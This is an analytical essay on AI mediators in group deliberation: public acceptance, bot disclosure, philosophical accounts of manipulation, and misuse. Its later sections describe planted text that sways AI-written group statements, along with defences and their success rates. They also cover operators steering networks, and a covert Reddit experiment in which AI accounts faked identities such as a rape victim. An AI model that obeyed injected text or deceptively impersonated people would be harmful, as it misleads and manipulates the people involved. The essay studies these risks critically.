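Tessler and colleagues measured how people responded to the Habermas Machine once they had joined a paid experiment, but a real citizens' assembly has to persuade people to come. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans how interested they would be in joining online discussions. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The descriptions randomly assigned three tasks to AI tools and three to human moderators.

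The share of people who were interested fell from 47.4% with human moderators to 40.0% with AI moderators, and the share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Of the 761 people who showed no interest in at least one AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

The drop was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or thought a machine could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" based on attitudes to AI rather than on education or income. This divide would be most damaging if the topic were AI itself, because an AI-run assembly on regulating AI could lose many of the people most worried about it.

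These answers may exaggerate the problem. Nobody received a real invitation, and each person saw both AI and human versions, which could have drawn attention to the difference. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' study preferred having an AI facilitator after trying one, though they had already agreed to take part. A more informative test would invite people to a real assembly, mention the AI in a random half of the invitations, and compare how many people from each half attend.

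*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), by the same two researchers as the German study, found a different result for political campaigns. In the study, 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK read about a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. They judged contact with a chatbot less acceptable than contact with a human campaigner, and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less interested in taking part. A conversation with a campaign is very different from a discussion among citizens, so this isn't a replication of the German study. But it suggests that people can disapprove of an AI's involvement without losing interest in taking part.

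### What could explain the different results?

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. It distinguishes responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to return a favour. Someone may cooperate with a machine because doing so benefits them, without feeling that they owe the machine anything.

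*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 146 studies, supports this distinction. The studies compared artificial and human partners of similar ability. People were clearly less generous to artificial partners, for example when deciding how much money to share, and felt less guilt about treating them badly. But they trusted artificial partners about as much as human ones, and made similar strategic choices with both in economic games.

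This fits the low offers in the bargaining game, where players could be generous in sharing points, and the high cooperation with GPT-5.2, where both players had a good reason to keep cooperating. It doesn't explain why people held back from cooperating with S++, since that game also rewarded long-term cooperation. Communication may explain the difference, because players had to guess S++'s strategy, whereas GPT-5.2 could tell them its plan and then follow it.

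The feedback people receive probably matters too. Mutzner and colleagues' players saw only the group's total contribution, and Verginer and colleagues' players saw how popular each option was. The label had little effect in either experiment. It had more effect when people could see what a particular partner did and respond directly. Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that the two other humans in each group helped. They cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. The gap closed only when players could both reward and punish one another.

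Disclosing that a mediator is an AI could reduce cooperation less than disclosing that a partner is one. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperate with a bot give something up to benefit it. A facilitator or a planner that recommends links takes no share of the gains, so people's obligations are still to one another. The marked bots in Shirado and Christakis's public goods game, which helped mainly by offering to cut links, also remained effective. But none of these experiments used the same AI as a partner in some groups and a helper in others, and the German survey found reluctance about AI even as a helper.

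Growing familiarity with AI may help a little. In Germany, the gap in willingness to take part was smaller by about a tenth of its average size for each extra point on a scale of experience with AI. This is only a correlation, and people who like AI may simply use it more. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the bargaining gap persisted in 2026, as did the low cooperation with GPT-5.2 when people couldn't chat.

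### Presence, identity and objective

Disclosure can mean at least three things, and most experiments test only one of them:

| What people learn | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Some members of this group may be bots." | Almost never tested separately |
| Identity | "This member is a bot." | Tested in most of the experiments above |
| Objective | "This bot is trying to separate you from people who defect." | Not compared with saying nothing in any of the live groups above |

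Telling someone in a two-player game that a bot is present also tells them which player it is. In a larger group, people who know that a bot is present, but not which member it is, might become wary of everyone. In Harrell and Traeger's first experiment, meeting an acknowledged bot made people more doubtful about a real person, which gives some reason for this concern.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also note that a bot can't ask people for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. They suggest that people could instead agree to a general policy, much as orchestras agreed to hear musicians from behind a screen so that juries couldn't discriminate. People would then know that some of their partners might be machines, but not which ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a bot would keep its advantage under those conditions, because the people who played with a hidden bot had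 been told it was human, and may have believed it.

The campaign study is the closest test of disclosing an objective. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch varied who would make contact, and they also told some people that the campaign wanted to inform them and others that it wanted to persuade them. The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale, with the US figure first and the UK figure second.

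| | AI instead of a human | Persuading instead of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | +0.02, −0.03 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Sense that it threatened their freedom | +0.19, +0.27 | +0.87, +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.57 |

Using AI had no significant effect on interest in either country, and persuasion had a significant effect on it only in the UK. People's sense of freedom depended much more on the campaign's aim than on whether it used AI. Combining AI with persuasion was no worse than expected from their separate effects. In the UK, AI made less difference to several of the answers when people already knew that the aim was to persuade them.

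People might react similarly to a mediator that openly tries to change how they behave. But these campaigns were meant to make people abandon a view they cared about, whereas members of a group may share a mediator's goal of making everyone better off. Everyone in the study was also told about some objective, so the results don't show how people would have reacted if they hadn't been told the campaign's aims.

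Explaining an objective could also help people exploit it. Someone who knew how Koster and colleagues' learned planner encouraged players to contribute could return nothing and wait for its next generous offer. However, players who had read about the simpler formula still kept the common pool productive. A direct test would use the same mediator for every group and randomly vary what groups were told: nothing, that a mediator was present, which member it was, or both which member it was and its objective.

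## When does helping a group become manipulating it?

Help becomes manipulation, roughly, when the mediator's influence works only because people don't know about it, distorts their view of the choice, or makes them worse off for refusing. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. Their accounts mostly concern one person influencing another, so they can leave out ways of changing a group's decision without misleading or pressuring any of its members.

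The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) is a good guide to the dispute, though its author, Robert Noggle, is also a party to it. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. But plenty of innocent influence, such as dressing up for a job interview, is also neither of these. Accounts of manipulation try to explain which kinds of influence deserve the criticism that the word usually implies.

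### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The manipulator usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as a mood or a common error of reasoning. (Their shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes exploiting weaknesses part of the definition, but in the longer one only the hiddenness is strictly necessary.)

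Susser and colleagues' main example is a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who openly put martinis in front of this person are tempting them but not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and take it into account. Other friends, who know the person worries about gaining weight, secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the person would agree that it was the better decision. By the same reasoning, a bot that secretly helped a group reach an outcome everyone wanted would still be manipulating them.

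Nobody can know everything that affects a choice, so this account must limit what people need to be able to see. Susser and colleagues suggest that an influence is hidden if it violates assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to add them, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the real purpose would be hidden. People therefore need a roughly correct idea of what a mediator is for, but they don't need to understand its neural network. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, likewise defines AI manipulation by an objective that the system hides from the user.

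The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an obvious guilt trip. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. His aim is plain, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Susser and colleagues classify such cases as coercion if the target can't resist. If she can, they argue, she has made her own decision for a bad reason.

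Most people would call the father manipulative, and "coercion" is a strong word for a parent's nagging, even if using it keeps the definition tidy. If a facilitator kept telling the only dissenter how disappointed the others would be, the fact that everyone could read the messages would hardly excuse it.

### Influence that distorts the choice

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising. It leaves out guilt trips and exaggerated claims, because someone who gives in to them is still thinking. But if any non-rational influence counts, the definition is too broad and includes even a frightening film about texting while driving. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests a middle course, defining manipulation as influence that doesn't respect a person's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice".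 This fits many cases but doesn't specify how much respect is enough.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, is more specific. People have three psychological "levers", and each has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters.

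Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs. This is true but irrelevant, and he says it to make her anxious enough to give in. An AI facilitator's summary can similarly direct a group's attention to the wrong things without containing any false statements.

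In another example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew this, so she learns nothing from the sulking, but it gives his preference more weight than their rule allows. A facilitator could likewise give one group member's preference extra weight by repeating that person's proposal more often than anyone else's.

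Nagging is also a problem for this account, because a teenager who keeps asking for a phone until a parent gives in may not have created any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle's more recent answer, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment. Trickery and pressure would then both lead people into mistakes. But the parent might reasonably decide that an evening's peace is worth the price of a phone, in which case it is hard to identify a mistake.

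The ideals are also open to dispute. Noggle admits that there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant. In many group discussions, people are arguing about exactly that, so a mediator that tried to keep everyone's attention on the relevant facts would sometimes be taking sides.

### Pressure short of coercion

A third group of philosophers treats non-coercive pressure as a form of manipulation. The encyclopedia gives an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a patient takes a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. The patient could say no, but it would be awkward. An AI mediator could create similar pressure if people took its suggestions for an expert's verdict, or if it kept asking the last dissenter to reconsider.

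Manipulation can't be defined only as pressure, because a skilled liar can manipulate people without it. Most supporters of the pressure account accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Pressure is also sometimes fair. In a social dilemma, people who stop contributing until the others do their share put pressure on free-riders, and few would call them manipulative. The philosopher Joel Rudinow argues that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness that would make the person unable to resist. Cutting a link to someone who defects usually wouldn't be manipulative by this test, but threatening a lonely person with exclusion from a group might be.

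### Four elements for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements that a definition of manipulation by AI might include and explains why each is hard to apply.

| Element | What it means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people in this way raises the system's score in training | A system may never act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one |
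| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | People are ignorant of many things about any AI, and it is unclear which ones matter |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been otherwise | Somebody has to choose the comparison |

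Incentives are the easiest to analyse. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to what they affect, and from there to the system's score. If a path from the actions to the score runs through people's behaviour, the system has an incentive to change that behaviour. In McKee and colleagues' network game, the path ran from the planner's recommendations to people's links, then to their choices, and then to the money they earned, which was part of the planner's score.

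Almost any mediator trained to help people cooperate will have an incentive like this, because its job is to change behaviour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a program that teaches mathematics, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. It is more informative to check whether the mediator can succeed in ways its designers didn't want. A system trained to write popular statements can score well by expressing common ground clearly, but perhaps also by being vague or flattering. Carroll and colleagues warn that language models trained on human approval may learn to sound authoritative even when they are wrong.

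Whether a mediator harms people depends on what we compare its effects with. People's views change anyway, so comparing them with the views they started with would make all learning look suspicious. It is better to compare them with the views people would have held without the system, but "without the system" could mean with no mediator, a human mediator or another AI. The common-pool planner, for example, looks helpful compared with the proportional rule, but might not compared with a group that could talk and make its own rule.

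Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The father's guilt trip is a problem for this view too.

### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

Susser and colleagues hold that influence is manipulation only if someone means to hide it. They see accidental influence as a normal part of life, unlike secret meddling. On this view, a language model that accidentally shifts a group's decision isn't manipulating anyone, however large the shift.

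Carroll and colleagues use a looser idea of intent that doesn't require a mind. One could test for it by changing the situation so that a behaviour no longer has its usual effect, then seeing whether the system adapts. Suppose people stopped responding when a facilitator repeated a proposal. If the facilitator switched to another tactic that moved the money in the same direction, that would look like intent. If it kept summarising as before, the original shift in the money was probably a by-product.

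Klenk avoids the question of whether a machine has intentions by defining manipulation as careless influence. On this account, a manipulator uses an effective method without caring whether it shows people good reasons for what they do. The encyclopedia mentions a related possibility, that an algorithm can count as manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. Developers then couldn't excuse themselves by saying they never looked for side effects.

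The objection is that carelessness is too broad a test for manipulation. People influence each other without thinking all the time, and a colleague who enthuses about a favourite charity isn't manipulating anyone. But a company that puts the same mediator into thousands of groups has more influence than one colleague, and more opportunity to check what the mediator does.

A sensible compromise is to treat an unintended shift as steering at first, but as manipulation if the people responsible leave it in place once they know about it or could easily have found out. Before Parisi and colleagues measured where the money went, a developer might honestly have believed that a facilitator with no goal beyond agreement would not affect the allocation, but that belief is harder to excuse now.

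### Are nudges manipulative?

A nudge changes how people's options appear, without removing any of them or significantly changing what they cost. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. A more troubling example is a surgeon who, wanting a patient to agree to an operation, describes it as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Both descriptions are true, but some evidence suggests more patients agree when they hear the first.

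Defenders of nudges often reply that some arrangement is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one first. The encyclopedia's reply is that this doesn't justify every arrangement. Its example is Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

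The unavoidability argument works better for some mediators than for others. Somebody has to speak first in a discussion, and a summary has to mention one proposal before the rest, though a designer can randomise or rotate the order instead of choosing the one that produces a preferred result. Adding bots that offer people the chance to cut links to defectors is optional, so a designer who adds them needs a justification beyond the fact that people's links would have changed anyway.

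Susser and colleagues think the manipulative nudges are those that are hidden and exploit a weakness. They are unsure about a nudge in Minnesota, where the state told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping to persuade the rest to pay. The information was true, but its purpose may have been hidden.

A mediator could do something similar by telling a group that most of its members contributed in the last round. That seems acceptable, since conditional cooperators have good reason to want to know. But the mediator would also have to report the rounds in which most people gave nothing. If it mentioned only the good ones, people would overestimate how far they could rely on each other.

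### Why groups are different

A mediator can sometimes choose a group's decision without changing anyone's mind. Suppose three people have to choose between a park, a library and a road:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Road |
| Ben | Library | Road | Park |
| Cleo | Road | Park | Library |

They vote on two options, then put the winner against the remaining one. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. The result therefore depends on the agenda:

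| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park or library | Park | Park or road | Road |
| Library or road | Library | Library or park | Park |
| Road or park | Road | Road or library | Library |

The option that enters the voting last wins, so a mediator that knew what everyone wanted could pick the result by setting the order of the votes, even if all three people were well informed and voted honestly. They could object that the mediator had secretly made the choice for them, but not that the group had chosen wrongly, because whichever option won, two of the three would have preferred another one.

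According to the encyclopedia, the political scientist William Riker called this kind of tactic "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win". The main accounts of manipulation barely cover it. Noggle's 1996 article excludes cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances, comparing them to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse. Susser and colleagues set aside the manipulation of institutions to focus on individuals. In the voting example, nobody has a false belief or feels any pressure, and everyone votes as they would have anyway.

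Besides setting the agenda, a mediator can decide who speaks first, which proposals the group hears again, and who meets whom. These choices can affect people the mediator never addresses. When a bot offers a cooperator the chance to drop a defector, the cooperator gains a useful option and can decline it. If the cooperator accepts, the defector loses the link without having any say. Judging the offer only by its effect on the cooperator would overlook the defector's loss.

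Getting consent is harder too. If each of 16 people independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a mediator, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore rule out mediators in many groups, and in almost all large ones. A group could take a majority vote instead, but it isn't clear that a majority can consent for the rest.

Whether helping a group becomes manipulating it probably depends on what the mediator does. Groups often settle shared rules, such as the order of business or how to divide a common fund, by majority vote, and those who lose usually accept the result if the procedure was fair. But a majority can't consent on a dissenter's behalf to having someone secretly use the dissenter's fears to influence them, just as relatives can't overrule a competent patient's decision about surgery.

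It is fair to hold a mediator to a stricter standard than an opponent in a negotiation. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship. People expect some bluffing from an opponent, but not from a mediator that claims to help everyone.

### Five cases

The table applies four of the accounts to mediators from the earlier sections. It leaves out the account based on bypassing reason, because none of these mediators literally does that.

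| Case | Hidden influence | Distorted choice | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed bots that offer to cut ties | Yes | Partly, because players take the bots for people | Only on those cut off | Probably not |
| The same bots, disclosed | Not if their purpose is clear | No | Only on those cut off | Probably not |
| A planner whose strategy nobody can see | Only if someone hides it deliberately | Not clearly | Little, if people can refuse | Yes, if nobody studies what it does |
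| A statement chosen for predicted approval | Not if people know how the system works | Yes, if the wording is meant to hide real disagreement | Little | Possibly |
| A facilitator that shifts money by summarising | No, because nobody intends it | In effect, but not on purpose | Little | Yes, once the developer should know |

The undisclosed bots come closest to a clear case of manipulation. Players didn't know that bots were taking part, or that anyone was trying to sort them by their behaviour. On Susser and colleagues' account, this is enough to make the bots manipulative, even though most people in the group benefited and each offer gave the player true and relevant information, since the other person really had defected.

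Disclosing what the bots are for removes most of the problem for the people who receive their offers. Shirado and Christakis didn't tell players the bots' purpose, but many could probably have guessed it after a few offers to drop defectors. Disclosure doesn't help the defectors, who still can't contest being cut off.

The accounts differ most about the planner. Players can refuse each recommendation but can't see the overall pattern. Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't apply if the strategy is obscure only because neural networks are hard to understand, since nobody has deliberately hidden it. Carroll and colleagues' framework gives more cause for concern, since the planner has an incentive to change people's behaviour and they are largely unaware of how it does so. McKee and colleagues' attempt to reduce the planner to a simple formula therefore has practical value, because it produced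 a strategy that an operator could explain to the group.

The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The Habermas Machine partly fits this description, because it selects the wording it predicts people will accept, whether or not the reasons in it are good. But the group wants a statement that its members can approve, so their approval isn't a means to some further end, such as selling a product. They can also criticise the draft before they vote. The concern about manipulation becomes serious if people approve the same words while understanding them differently. One way to check would be to ask each member privately what the statement commits the group to.

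Whether the facilitator's influence counts as manipulation depends almost entirely on whether manipulation requires intent. Either way, people giving money to charity would want to know that the choice of facilitator could affect who gets it.

### Conditions for acceptable influence

Each account identifies something that can go wrong, so a mediator's designers don't have to decide which definition is correct. They can try to meet all of these conditions:

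1. *Openness.* People know that the mediator is there, what it is trying to achieve and roughly how it works. Its influence doesn't depend on their ignorance of any of this.
2. *Relevance.* It influences people through accurate information and real options. It doesn't exploit their weaknesses or give one proposal extra prominence without a reason that the group could accept.
3. *Freedom to refuse.* People can ignore or reject its suggestions without the mediator punishing or pestering them.
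4. *Care.* Whoever runs it looks for unintended effects, including changes in what groups decide and who gains or loses, and corrects them.
5. *A fair say.* Everyone whom it significantly affects, including people it never addresses, has some way to question its rules, challenge a decision or leave.

The fifth condition is based on problems that arise in groups rather than on the accounts of manipulation, and it has more to do with legitimacy. Without it, a majority could still use a mediator that met the other four conditions against a minority.

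Some people will find these conditions too strict. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen also sees much everyday manipulation as a "social lubricant" that eases awkwardness and helps people cooperate. Good human mediators change the subject when tempers rise, without saying why. Openness can also reduce cooperation, as sometimes happens when people learn that a partner is a bot. If everyone earns more when a bot's identity stays hidden, one could argue that the secrecy wrongs no one.

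A facilitator can be open without explaining everything it does. It can tell people at the start that it will try to keep the discussion calm, and then change the subject without giving a reason each time. Some loss of cooperation may still be unavoidable, and a facilitator that meets the conditions has to accept it.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about what is good for them. That argument is weak in a game where the researchers set every payoff, but much stronger in a workplace, where a bot that weakens a link between two colleagues has incomplete information about what the relationship is worth to them. Even so, most philosophers would allow manipulation to prevent a great harm, and a mediator that had to calm an armed confrontation could reasonably not disclose its methods.

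Critics could also argue that the conditions permit too much. A mediator trained on thousands of simulated people to produce a certain behaviour seems to treat the group as a machine to operate, even if it is open about this. Openness may not weaken its influence, since Verginer and colleagues found that labelling a crowd as bots barely changed people's choices. Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers would count all intentional influence by an AI as manipulative, even if it does no harm.

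That rule would also forbid the mathematics program, even for a student who asked for its help. But the critics are right that disclosure isn't enough, so the conditions also cover how the influence works and whom it affects.

The conditions are least adequate for someone who objects to a mediator and can't leave, such as an employee whose team has to use one. If the mediator is a facilitator, the employer could let that person mute its messages, although the messages would still affect the rest of the discussion. Muting wouldn't help if the mediator is a planner that divides the team's budget. The employee would then need a vote on the rule the planner follows and someone who can overturn its decisions.

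## How easily can a mediator be turned to someone else's ends?

The people who run a mediator can misuse it most easily, because they choose its objective and often decide who sees what. Participants can also distort a statement that an AI writes for the group, and the defences tested so far are only partly effective. Changing people's opinions slowly and secretly seems harder. The only long test found a very small effect, but each person used the chatbot alone, and a mediator in a group would have more opportunities to influence people.

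### Choosing who sees whom

A mediator that sets the order of votes can pick the winner, as in the earlier example of the park, the library and the road. A mediator that controls a group's connections can also tilt a vote by choosing whose intentions each person sees. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) call this "information gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing voting districts so that one party wins more seats than its votes would justify.

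They tested it with 2,520 people. Each game had 24 players in two equal parties, yellow and purple. For four minutes, players could change their vote while watching a poll of some of the other players. If one party got more than 60% of the vote, its members received a payoff of 2 and the other party's members 0.5. Otherwise nobody received anything, so players preferred losing to a deadlock.

In the basic version, everyone's poll covered three players from each party. Here is another way to arrange polls of six:

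| Who sees the poll | Yellow players in it | Purple players in it | Likely prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 yellow players | 4 | 2 | Yellow wins |
| 6 purple players | 4 | 2 | Yellow wins |
| The other 6 purple players | 0 | 6 | Purple wins |

Every player still appears in six polls, so all have equal influence. But three quarters of the players see a poll that points to a yellow win, while purple wastes half of its influence on six of its own members. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, about half of the players switched sides when their poll showed the other party winning, and almost nobody switched in other cases. If three of the six misled purple players switch, yellow wins with 15 of the 24 votes, or 62.5%.

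Stewart and colleagues measure this using each player's "influence assortment". It equals Δ, the share of a player's poll that comes from the player's own party, when Δ is at least one half, and −(1 − Δ) otherwise. In the table, yellow players average 0.67 and purple players 0.17. The 0.5 gap between the parties is the same as in the experiment's gerrymandered games.

The researchers also tested bots that always voted for their own party. In some games they placed six bots where they would help one side.

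| Condition | Average vote for the favoured party (yellow if neither) | Games that either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Polls arranged to favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 51% | 15% |
| Bots placed evenly for both parties | 50% | 0% |

Rearranging the polls affected the vote more than adding bots, even though bots made up a quarter of the group. The bots tilted the vote, but the party they favoured didn't win significantly more often than its opponents. They mainly caused deadlock, so they would be more useful to someone who wanted to prevent a decision. The study didn't test the same bots in random positions, so its results can't separate the effect of their placement from that of their stubbornness.

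McKee and colleagues' planner recommended links that would raise earnings. An operator could have a similar planner maximize a different score, such as the vote for one option, and people would still see only harmless-looking recommendations. Nobody has tested this with people. An uneven network isn't proof of manipulation, though, because Stewart and colleagues found significant gaps between governing and opposition parties in six of eight European legislative chambers. Abuse is also hard to rule out in advance. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes a proof that deciding whether a network could mislead more than half of its members about the majority view is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

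An operator can also influence what a group agrees on by filling it with AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike. At three quarters, agreement was high again, but people had moved towards the agents' descriptions, which listed triangles and squares, whereas the more human-led groups had described a sitting rabbit.

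A single instruction changed this influence. When the researchers told agents in the one-third condition to hold on to their own descriptions, agreement fell by 10%, but the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the words more than doubled.

### Planting text in a group statement

A participant can't change a mediator's objective, but a dishonest one can submit text meant to influence the model instead of an honest opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this on general-purpose models, using opinions from the 2023 experiments with the Habermas Machine. The models wrote group statements with and without planted text, and a classifier judged whether each statement agreed with a proposal, disagreed with it or was ambiguous.

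The statements were most vulnerable when opinion was evenly split. Planted text pushing for agreement changed 79% of the statements that had been ambiguous, compared with 58% of those that had opposed the proposal. One dishonest participant can therefore do the most damage in close disputes, when a group most needs a fair mediator. In nearly every model, planted text also worked more often when it favoured right-wing unionist parties than when it favoured left-wing pro-independence parties.

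Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the smaller models, one at a time:

| Defences | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Screening out suspicious text | 47.7% |
| The above, plus replacing opinions with structured summaries | 41.6% |
| All of the above, plus training the model to count opinions before writing | 20.2% |

Screening caught more than 99% of the planted text, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten percentage points. Much of the measured failure must therefore have had another cause. The model was probably bad at working out which side had more support, which would explain why teaching it to count helped most. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack, though some of these may have been corrections.

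These were simple attacks, and an attacker can study any published detector to find a way around it. But the models worked alone, whereas the Habermas Machine lets people criticise a draft and vote on the finalists. A group of five would probably notice a statement that contradicted most of them. Noticing this would be much harder for a thousand people who had never read one another's opinions.

One person could also pose as many participants. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that coordinated AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Their co-authors include Nicholas Christakis, who helped design the cooperative bots described earlier, and Audrey Tang, who led Taiwan's consultation on Uber. Their warning is a forecast rather than an experimental result. Some protections for minorities would make the problem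 worse. Polis, for example, scores each opinion group's support separately, so a block of fake accounts that voted alike could lower the score of a statement that every real participant liked. Recruiting participants at random and checking their identities would help.

### An AI that argues openly

An AI can also be a very effective advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Some of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy question in a text chat. The table shows how far people moved towards that position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a neutral chat.

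| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Extra effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Both argued openly, but the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human or AI.

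The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People were bad at spotting false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

This matters for facilitators, which can write far more than the people they are helping. A word limit would be a simple but partial safeguard, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

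Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading does little to protect a group that votes as soon as the discussion ends.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, these users had not agreed to take part in a study. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, a language model chose the best, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts.

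The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to a reply that changes or seriously challenges their view, or about one for every 13 comments. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, AI posts were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This figure is weak evidence. The researchers withdrew their draft, and the comparison wasn't randomised because human users choose which posts to answer.

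The accounts also lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) says they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments the moderators released. About 43% claimed a personal, social or professional identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. The data don't show how much these claims contributed to the deltas.

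In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers cite the danger of malicious actors manipulating public opinion as a reason for the study. They told the moderators about the study only after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said that the subject was important, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first.

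The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that after the public reaction, the university opened an investigation and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, considered legal action.

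### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

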